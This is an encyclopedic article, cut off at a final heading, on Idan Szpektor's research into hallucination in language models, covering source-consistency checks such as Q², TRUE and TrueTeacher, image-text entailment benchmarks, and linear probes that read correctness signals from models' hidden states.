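# Idan Szpektor on Truthfulness Signals and Hallucination in Language Models

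## Szpektor's career and the measurement of consistency with a source

Idan Szpektor is a computer scientist at Google Research who works on natural language processing. Much of his research concerns the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to write fluent sentences that are false or not supported by the document the model was given. With various co-authors, he first studied how to check a generated text against its source, and later whether a model's internal states carry information about the correctness of its answers and how training can reduce errors.

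### Career

Szpektor's home page lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science (1997) and a master's in natural language processing (2005), both from Tel Aviv University, and a doctorate from Bar-Ilan University (2009). His doctoral supervisor was Ido Dagan, who had helped launch a series of public challenges on textual entailment, the question of whether one text follows from another. Szpektor spent seven years at Yahoo Research. His papers from the early 2010s in dblp, a computer science bibliography, deal largely with the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, on problems such as which user should get which question and whether a question will be answered.

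He is now a principal research scientist and manager at Google Research, where he leads work on grounding (tying what a model writes to a text or image source), factuality, multilingual models and reinforcement learning. His latest papers listed by Google Research include *Location Not Found* (2026) and a paper on a method for moving step-by-step reasoning from the written text into the model's internal computation. *Location Not Found* tested 32 models on questions whose answers differ by country and found that they favored US answers even in other languages.

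Szpektor's positions are known mainly from joint papers. He co-authored the five main papers below but is first author of none, so their findings belong to the teams. One of the few texts under his name alone is the abstract of *Textual Entailment*, a talk from his doctoral years. It presents entailment as a generic framework for handling the many ways language can express the same meaning, with uses in question answering, information extraction, search and summarisation. The papers of the 2020s apply that framework to machine-generated text.

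### How a model writes, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × …

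Suppose a model, after "The capital of Australia is", gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. A program that always takes the most probable token will print "Canberra", while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will print "Sydney" about three times in ten. The probabilities measure how well a token continues the text, and they correspond to truth only to the extent that the training text and later training have made true continuations likely.

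To compute these probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for that token, called a hidden state, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. Hidden states don't appear in the output, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record them.

In the broadest sense, a hallucination is any false or unsupported output of a language model, but authors narrow the definition in different ways. Under the fact-checking prompt in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), a statement is hallucinated when it contradicts verifiable information about the world. Rashtchian and Morange (2026), in an article for Google Cloud, use the word only when a model lacks the correct facts and confidently invents an answer. If a model has stored the correct date but outputs the wrong one, it has hallucinated under the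 first definition but not the second. Szpektor's papers from 2021 to 2023 instead measure agreement with a given source.

### Entailment and consistency

One text entails another if a reader can infer the truth of the second from the first. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911" entails "Marie Curie won more than one Nobel Prize". The reverse is not true, because the second sentence doesn't give the years. Researchers also call the task of recognizing entailment natural language inference, or NLI. An NLI model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

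Factual consistency applies this idea to generated text. A summary is consistent with its article when the article supports all the factual information in it. In an example from *TRUE* (2022), by Or Honovich and colleagues, a news report described the death of the US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly at 92. A machine-written summary gave her age as 87, so it was inconsistent with the report.

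Suppose the article itself had printed 87 by mistake. The same summary would then be consistent with the article but false, and a summary that gave the true age would count as an error. Honovich and colleagues accept this consequence. They exclude outside knowledge from their definition because what a person takes to be true depends on that person's knowledge, values and beliefs, while everyone can read the source. This makes the labels much cleaner, but someone else has to check that the source is accurate.

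### Checking a text by asking questions

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) built *Q²*, a consistency check for dialogue systems that must base their replies on a given passage. Counting shared words works poorly because it penalizes good replies that paraphrase the passage and can miss errors when a reply uses the right words in the wrong order, so Q² generates questions instead.

One system, given a passage that read "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species", replied that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² marks the names and noun phrases in the reply, including "vulnerable species". A question-generating model then writes a question that this phrase answers, "What are they reliant on?" A question-answering model answers it from the reply, and Q² discards the question if the answer isn't "vulnerable species". The same model then answers the question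 from the passage and returns "conservation". The question scores 0 because the two answers conflict.

If the reply's answer and the passage's answer are identical, the question scores 1. If they differ, an NLI model takes the question with the passage's answer as premise and the question with the reply's answer as hypothesis. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral result is scored by the word overlap between the answers. This allows "LA" to match "Los Angeles", though they share no words. If the passage holds no answer, the question scores 0. For example, one system called coffee "very acidic" when the passage said only "slightly acidic", so the passage had no answer to "What is very acidic?" The reply's score is the average over all questions.

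Szpektor and his colleagues hand-labelled replies from two dialogue systems until they had 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent ones for each, choosing inconsistent replies that were hard to spot. The average Q² score for consistent replies was 0.70 for one system and 0.76 for the other, while for inconsistent replies it was 0.24 and 0.14. With a cut-off at 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of replies correctly, against 65.3% for an NLI model that compared the whole reply with the whole passage. Users can also see which question failed, which most scores of this kind do not allow.

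Q² is weakest at scoring small talk. The reply "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue" was faithful to its passage, but Q² generated the question "What is purple?" with the expected answer "my favorite color", which lowered the reply's score.

### One scale for many methods

By 2022 researchers had many such checks but had mostly tried each on a single task. *TRUE* compared 12 methods on 11 datasets in which people had already judged texts against sources. Five datasets contain summaries, three contain dialogue, two contain claims for fact verification and one contains paraphrases. *TRUE* converted every judgement to yes or no. Where experts had rated consistency from 1 to 5, a summary counted as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5.

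They scored the methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of inconsistent texts that a method catches against the share of consistent texts that it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the method ranks a random inconsistent text as more suspect than a random consistent one. If two inconsistent texts get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two consistent texts get 0.6 and 0.1, then three of the four pairs of an inconsistent and a consistent text are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though the papers multiply these values by 100. Researchers don't need to choose a cut-off to calculate AUC, but anyone who wants to use the method as a filter still has to choose one.

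| Method in *TRUE* | How it scores a text | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | averages the next three scores | 86.0 |
| NLI model (T5-11B) | tests whether the source entails the whole text | 81.5 |
| SummaC | runs NLI on pairs of sentences | 81.4 |
| Q² | compares answers to generated questions | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | uses the probability a language model gives the text | 72.2 |
| BERTScore | compares vectors for the words | 71.4 |
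| Word overlap (F1) | counts shared tokens | 63.8 |

The averages cover nine datasets and exclude two that overlapped with SummaC's training data. Methods based on entailment and question answering clearly scored highest, and the gain from averaging their scores suggests that they fail on different texts. Testing on a single dataset could have been misleading. On one dialogue dataset, plain word overlap scored 86.4, higher than all three of the top methods, because grounded replies there happened to copy much more of their source.

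All the leading methods lost accuracy on sources longer than 200 tokens, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct texts. For example, one reply described "philately" as a French word, but according to the source it is the English version of a French word. None of the three methods detected the error. Averaging over questions or sentences inevitably dilutes an error like that.

Some of the human labels are also wrong. Honovich and colleagues reread 80 texts that all three leading methods had misclassified and found the human label wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100, they found 10 wrong labels. Labeling errors therefore explain some of the gap between the score of 86 and a perfect 100.

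### A large model as teacher

The NLI model in TRUE improved with size, and a smaller version averaged 76.8. However, it was trained on short premises, and news articles are long. Researchers had tried to fill this gap with artificial examples made by altering human-written summaries, but the alterations often don't work as intended. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an earlier method called Falsesum, using an article about a fire engine that was nearly swallowed by a "water-logged sinkhole". Falsesum changed "sinkhole" to "water" in the summary and labelled the new version inconsistent, although the article supports it.

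TrueTeacher starts from errors that models actually make. The team trained five summarising models of different sizes, all from Google's T5 family, and ran them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article, which produced 1.4 million examples. Using models of different sizes gave a range of errors, since FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent and 14% of the largest's. The team then trained T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, on these examples and the older NLI data.

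On the five summarisation datasets in TRUE, the average AUC of that smaller judge rose from 82.7 to 87.8. Its teacher, FLAN-PaLM, scored 84.9 despite being about fifty times larger. Gekhman and colleagues attributed the student's higher score to specialisation, since it had learned one task from over a million examples of the right kind of text, while FLAN-PaLM had learned many tasks.

Ten researchers checked 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, half "consistent" and half "inconsistent", and agreed with 89. The paper's precision figures imply that 10 of the 50 "consistent" labels were wrong, but only one of the 50 "inconsistent" labels was, so FLAN-PaLM missed inconsistencies far more often than it raised false alarms. Filtering the data for more accurate labels did not improve the student model, which suggests that it tolerates a fair amount of noise.

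The better evidence for the method comes from tests on unfamiliar articles. Adding 100,000 Falsesum examples to the NLI data raised T5-11B's score from 81.1 to 87.8 on articles from the collection used to make those examples, but lowered it from 85.0 to 75.4 on articles from another collection. Adding the same number of TrueTeacher examples instead gave scores of 87.9 and 86.0. TrueTeacher's machine-written summaries and FLAN-PaLM's labels both mattered. Relabelling Falsesum's summaries with FLAN-PaLM brought most of the gain, and so did using machine-written summaries with labels as poor as Falsesum's.

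### Images as premises

TRUE had left images to future work. Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is What You Read?*, extended the test to images by treating an image as the premise and a text as the hypothesis. The direction matters because a photograph always shows more than its caption mentions. A pair is aligned if the image correctly shows everything in the text, even if it also shows other things.

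Their benchmark, SeeTRUE, contains 31,855 image-text pairs, in which either the image or the text can be real or machine-made. To create hard negatives, the team had a language model contradict true captions by changing small details, such as replacing the knife beside the carrots with a spoon. Three crowd workers judged each pair in the newly labelled datasets, and all three agreed on 80% of the pairs.

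The paper tests two methods. The first, VQ², is Q² with an image in place of the passage. It turns the caption into questions and answers, rewrites each pair as a yes-or-no question, and uses the probability that a vision model answers "yes". The second trains a vision model directly on about 110,000 labelled pairs to decide whether an image entails a description. VQ² averaged an AUC of 80.0 without training on the task, compared with 72.7 for the best earlier method of that kind. The trained model averaged 82.9, and averaging the two methods' scores gave 84.1. The results in TRUE followed much the same pattern.

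Captions that differ only in word order remained hard to match to images. Winoground, one of the seven datasets, pairs captions such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" with two images. A method gets credit for a set only if all its matches are correct. VQ² scored 30.5%, compared with 85.5% for people and 16.7% for random choice.

The lowest-scoring question in VQ² also indicates where an image and its caption disagree. *Mismatch Quest* (2023), which Szpektor co-wrote, extended this with a version of the benchmark that explains each mismatch and identifies the words in the caption that cause it. Each explanation was condensed from three written by people.

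*RefVNLI* (2025) adds a further source, a reference picture of a particular subject, such as somebody's own dog. It evaluates images generated from a prompt and that picture, with one score for agreement with the prompt and another for whether the dog is still the same dog. The training data, 1.2 million triplets of reference image, prompt and target image, come mostly from video. Two frames of one dog train the model to ignore pose and lighting, and frames of two different dogs train it not to treat dogs as the same just because they share a breed. For finer detail, the team repainted parts of a subject in a still photograph and used the result as a negative example.

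The judge, which has 3 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 85.7 on whether an object had kept its identity, against 79.4 for a method that prompts OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The two scored about the same on agreement with the prompt. On landmarks, which its training data did not include, the judge scored lower on identity, at 82.2 against 89.9. It also has trouble when the reference and the new image differ in style, or when the prompt asks for a change to the subject itself.

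### What the judges leave out

The scores from 2021 to 2023 are outdated because they come from T5, PaLM and PaLI, which newer model families have replaced. GPT-4o is also several generations old. The protocol has lasted better. RefVNLI still reduces human ratings to yes or no and reports AUC, citing TRUE. In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) and Google Research launched FACTS Grounding, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, and promised to keep making it harder as models improve. By then, Szpektor and others had begun using entailment scores as a reward in training.

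All of these judges need a source to check the answer against, and many questions to a chatbot come without one. A search engine can supply documents, but a judge that relies on them will accept answers that repeat their errors.

The judges also score only the finished text. A summary that gives Schlafly's age as 87 gets the same low score whether the model that wrote it had the right age stored in its weights or her name never appeared in its training data. *DisentQA* (2023), by Ella Neeman, Szpektor and others, came closer to making that distinction. It used passages with altered facts to train question-answering models to give two answers, one from the passage and one from what the model had learned earlier. But both answers are still outputs, and the hidden states may carry information about the right answer even when the second answer is wrong.

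## Signals of correctness inside the model

Researchers usually look for signals of correctness with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates whether the model's answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used probes to argue that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. Szpektor is one of the paper's seven authors, and it appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most of its measurements have held up, but work from 2025 and 2026 has made the word "know" in its title harder to defend.

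### How a probe learns

To train a probe, researchers put thousands of questions with known answers to a model and mark each response right or wrong. For each response they record the hidden state **h** at one chosen token and layer, which in the models that Orgad and colleagues tested consists of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

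P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until right answers tend to get high probabilities and wrong answers low ones. The language model doesn't change. **w** is a direction in the space of hidden states, and an answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it. A "truth direction" in this literature is a vector of this kind. The researchers then test the probe on new questions and report its AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

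A probe will use anything in the hidden state that correlates with right answers. If a model does better on short questions, information about question length is enough to raise the probe's AUC above 0.5. A good score therefore shows that the hidden states contain something that predicts correctness, but further experiments are needed to identify it.

### Exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They used ten datasets covering trivia, film roles, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, entailment, the sentiment of film reviews and questions about a supplied document. They counted every kind of error as a hallucination and let the models answer freely, as a chatbot would.

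When a model answers in free text, researchers must choose which token to probe. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the response or of the prompt, but only "Hartford" determines whether this answer is right. Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer tokens" for tokens like this, which would change the answer's correctness if altered, whatever text follows. For open questions, a program searches the response for the known right answer and, if it isn't there, prompts Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the answer given. The tokens are therefore found in slightly different ways for right and wrong answers, which could in principle help the probe a little.

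| Detector (AUC, Mistral-7b-instruct) | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Lowest logit among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its exact answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

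TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and Winobias asks which of two people a pronoun refers to in sentences that may contradict gender stereotypes. On TriviaQA, moving the probe to the exact answer raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities, reached 0.75. The choice of token also mattered for that method, which scored only 0.63 when it used the lowest logit in the whole response.

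The probe in the third row used only the question, before the model had written anything, and scored 0.76 on TriviaQA. Much of the signal must therefore concern whether the model can answer the question at all. In most of the datasets, the signal was strong just after the prompt, faded as the response went on, and peaked at the exact answer.

Orgad and colleagues write that their probe beats all the baselines. This holds for the two instruction-tuned models in their main comparison, but not for every result in their appendix. For the base models on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens scored 0.85 to the probe's 0.84 for Mistral, and both methods scored 0.82 for Llama, so using the hidden states gave no advantage over using the output probabilities.

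### One notion of truth or several

If models had a single internal marker of truth, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. They counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets, so no result could fall below 0.5. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but with this scoring, that is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

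They then subtracted the AUC of the lowest-logit method, which needs no training and works on any dataset. The transferred probes rarely did better than the logits alone, so the apparent transfer gives no reason to believe in a shared internal code for truth. It could simply reflect the model's confidence, which is already visible in its output. However, two detectors can have the same AUC and still use different information, so the subtraction doesn't prove that the probes were detecting confidence. Some transfer did remain between tasks that require similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific encodings of truth.

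This put them at odds with Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that one direction separates true from false statements across several datasets. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler defended a version of that view in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that earlier probes had failed on negated sentences because they mixed the general truth direction with a second one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can separate the two directions. Both papers used short ready-made statements, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed answers that the models had written, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

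The best argument for a shared direction is that training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another can easily miss it. Training on trivia alone does not favour a general direction over a local one that works just as well on trivia. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying and colleagues, tested this with five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes transferred poorly from one type to another, but a probe trained on all five together performed strongly, so some general directions exist.

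By contrast, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined 16 models and found that common probes gave no reliable direction that transferred, even on short statements. Truth and falsehood were not opposite ends of one axis, and statements about invented places and drugs produced a third signal. Ying and colleagues also found that the specific directions steered a model's behavior better than the general ones. General and specific directions probably coexist, but the 2024 warning that a detector trained on one task may be close to useless on another still applies.

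### Thirty answers to one question

A model can give a wrong answer consistently or by chance. To tell these apart, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions into five types by the pattern of answers. The model may refuse at least half the time, be right at least half the time, repeat one wrong answer at least half the time, switch between a right and a wrong answer, or give more than ten different answers. These types cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's errors on TriviaQA, and some questions fit more than one type.

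The team trained probes to predict the error type from the hidden state of a single answer. Across the four models, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers and 0.85 to 0.88 for refusals, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for repeated wrong answers. Users would most want repeated wrong answers flagged, because asking again doesn't expose them. Probes usually predicted these errors much better on Winobias and arithmetic.

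In the last experiment, the probe for correctness scored all 30 answers to a question and picked the one with the highest score. When Mistral-7b-instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer.

| Questions (TriviaQA, Mistral-7b-instruct) | Most probable tokens | Majority vote | Probe's choice |
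|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| Right and wrong about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Over ten different answers, right at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 points for some types, and the middle rows of the table support this when the probe is compared with the model's ordinary answer. But these rows overstate the probe's advantage over majority vote. A majority vote must score zero on questions where most answers are the same wrong one, and the probe scores ten points lower than the vote on questions where the majority is right. Over all questions, the probe leads by four points. On TriviaQA with the base version of Mistral, the probe scored 62% and the vote 65%. The probe's gains on arithmetic were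 larger, from 57% to 70% for Mistral-7b-instruct.

The second row is still hard to explain away. On those questions, picking an answer at random would have been right 15% of the time, while the probe was right 53% of the time. The probe chose among 30 answers to the same question each time, so it can't have succeeded by detecting which questions were easy.

Orgad and colleagues present this selection as a diagnostic tool, not a cure for errors. They conjecture that a model fails to give the answer its probe ranks highest because training rewards likely continuations, so mechanisms that promote likely answers may override those that promote true ones.

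### What the probe may be reading

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025, revised 2026), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. They had models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly write "Chicago" because its training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together. For an obscure person, it may write "Portland" without drawing on any association with the name.

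To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. For Llama-3-8B, five detection methods distinguished unassociated errors from right answers with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. When trained to refuse, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors, but only 33% of associated ones when trained on those.

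This is strong evidence that a confident false association can resemble knowledge in the model's internal states, but it has limits. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, although they were more common for famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues also selected these errors for depending on the subject as heavily as right answers do, so part of the resemblance comes from the selection. However, interventions on other parts of the network, which played no role in the sorting, showed the same resemblance. Their probes also read the prompt, before the model has produced an answer. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probe scored nine points of AUC lower at that position than at the exact answer, so the best probe of 2024 has not been tested on associated errors. Even so, the probe on the prompt's last token reached 0.69 on these errors, where the output probability was at chance.

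Another test for knowledge is whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2024 study, used the hidden states of one model that had read a question to predict whether another model would answer it correctly. On full test sets, these predictions were about as good as those made from the answering model's own states. But models of similar size succeed or fail together on most questions, about 80% of them in the factual datasets, so a probe can predict one model's success from signs of the other's.

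Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states now had a small, consistent advantage on factual questions, mostly 0.02 to 0.03 of AUC averaged over layers, but no advantage in mathematics. This suggests that factual probes pick up something about what a particular model has stored, while mathematical ones mostly detect how hard the problem is. These probes also take only the question as input.

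Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, probed the written answer for the token where a hallucination begins. They fed text by Mistral-7B to SmolLM2, a model a quarter of its size, and applied classifiers to each model's hidden states. Their best classifier scored 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's, on a measure of precision and recall where guessing scores 0.005. However, the test contained only 57 such tokens, the experiment ran once, and simpler classifiers scored slightly higher with Mistral's hidden states. At most, the experiment shows that a model has no large advantage in finding its own errors.

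A probe may also be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer. That judgement usually matches whether the answer is correct, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the two differ. Four models answered questions and then judged their own answers. Lu took the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers as a truth direction and applied it to a different subject, from arithmetic to film roles or the reverse. In all eight tests, this direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.87.

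Unlike the probes of Cheang and Ashuach, Lu's directions come from the end of the answer. They suggest that a "universal" truth direction might reflect only the model's approval. But Lu chose confident disagreements, which may be rare, and used simple averages, whereas Orgad and colleagues trained a probe for each task. Orgad's probes can't just have repeated the model's stated opinion, since on Winobias the probe reached an AUC of 0.92, while asking the model gave 0.40.

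Much of the information that probes find may also be available in the model's output logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model's output was always "yes". A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, while the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" gave 0.89 without any training. The gap always favored "yes" but tended to be smaller for invalid conclusions, so moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

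Villuri and colleagues found that, for freely written answers, ten surface features of the text matched or beat probes when transferred to new data. They also warn that marking answers by rules can create a signal that probes then detect. Orgad and colleagues marked most of their datasets this way, but they checked the results by hand and found them almost always accurate.

### What survives of the 2024 claim

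The finding about exact answer tokens still holds, and a probe trained for one task is still useful. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) extends the second point to programming. On 444 tasks, a probe predicted from the prompt alone whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length. A probe could also do this by recognizing hard tasks, so the result is better evidence for error detection than for self-knowledge.

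The main evidence that models encode more about correctness than their output reveals now comes from comparing answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Features of the visible text predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did across questions, but the hidden states still carried a signal when two answers to the same question were compared.

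That is a narrower claim than the 2024 paper's title makes. Hidden states can help pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives, at least for some models and tasks. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on how much of the same information is already in the output probabilities, which majority voting measures only roughly. A stricter test would score the same candidate answers once from the hidden states and once from the output probabilities.

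## Hidden knowledge, and errors made despite knowing

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran that stricter test in *Inside-Out* and described knowledge as hidden when the hidden states ranked the answers better than the output probabilities did. Szpektor, one of the paper's eight authors, also co-wrote two papers that sort a model's errors by whether it knew the right answer, but they define knowing differently.

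### Knowledge as a ranking

The usual way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask once and mark the answer. But the answer can change with the phrasing of the question or the luck of sampling, and a model that answers "NYC" may not accept "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues instead collect many plausible answers to a question and measure how well a score *S* separates the right ones from the wrong ones:

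K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher *S*) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is 1 if every right answer scores above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. K is close to an AUC calculated within one question. The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the study used only one.

An external score can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

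The paper tests three external scores. The first is the probability of the whole answer. The second adjusts that probability for length, since a longer answer's probability is a product of more numbers below 1. For the third, P(True), the model is asked whether a proposed answer to the question is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "correct". The internal score comes from a linear probe.

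Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
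| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

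However, the probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off at 0.5 it would reject all six answers. "Volvo" also leads "BMW Group" by just 0.015. A K of 1 means that the probe puts the answers in the right order, not that it judges the top answer to be true.

### Answers that the models never gave

The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. About 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question, the team took the answer made of the most probable tokens and sampled 1,000 more. For the 64% of questions where none of these answers was correct, they added the correct one from the database Wikidata. Another language model graded the answers. In manual checks, 91% to 100% of the answers it had marked correct were correct,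 depending on the type of question.

The probe learned from one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, so detecting easy questions could help the probe only a little.

Models can often recognize an answer that they are unlikely to produce. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, and it explains most of the difference between the models' gaps, since Llama's would have been much larger without it.

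For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when it was added. Counting only the questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1% lowers the share to 7.2%.

The team then used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, much as Orgad and colleagues had done with 30.

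| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable tokens | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable whole answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

The paper reports a 12% relative gain in accuracy from the probe. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, and by only 1.4 points over choosing the most probable whole answer. Gemma had the largest gap in K and gained the least, so K is a poor guide to how much accuracy a probe can add. K averages over all the pairs, while choosing an answer depends only on which answer ranks first. A perfect judge would have reached 44%, so the probe missed many right answers that were among the samples.

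### How far the claim holds

The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three. With the probe held fixed, testing more external scores can only shrink the gap. A better internal score could widen it, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

The comparison was also uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the external scores were not. The probe could have learned what right answers tend to look like, although it can't have memorized the test answers, because the training and test questions did not overlap. All the right answers it trained on matched Wikidata's wording exactly, whereas the wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. If the probe learned to favor Wikidata's wording, this would have helped the answers that the team added by hand. A fairer test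 would train a classifier on the output probabilities with the same labels, and would include wrong answers in Wikidata's wording.

In the logic tests by Villuri and colleagues, the output logits held most of what a probe could find, so part of the gap might disappear with a better external score. But their problems state everything needed in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* tests stored facts. Moving a cut-off, as they propose, also would not change the order of the answers. The difference between the probe and the logits varied by task. When the smallest model had to track an ant's moves on a grid, the probe scored an AUC of 0.70 on short paths against 0.59 for the logits, and on long paths neither did much better than guessing.

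There is some independent reason to expect a larger gap for facts. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had a small advantage on factual questions but not in mathematics. This advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, as one would expect if the model were retrieving something from its own memory. *Inside-Out* therefore gives good evidence that hidden states can improve the ranking of factual answers, but its 40% gap is between one trained score and three untrained ones.

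Gekhman and colleagues also mention the risk that knowledge a model does not disclose could surface unexpectedly, revealing sensitive information or leading to outputs that nobody meant to share. Questions about spouses and record labels don't test this directly. But if a model can rank an answer first without producing it in 1,000 attempts, a long run of harmless samples is weak evidence that the model has not stored sensitive information.

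### Ignorance and error

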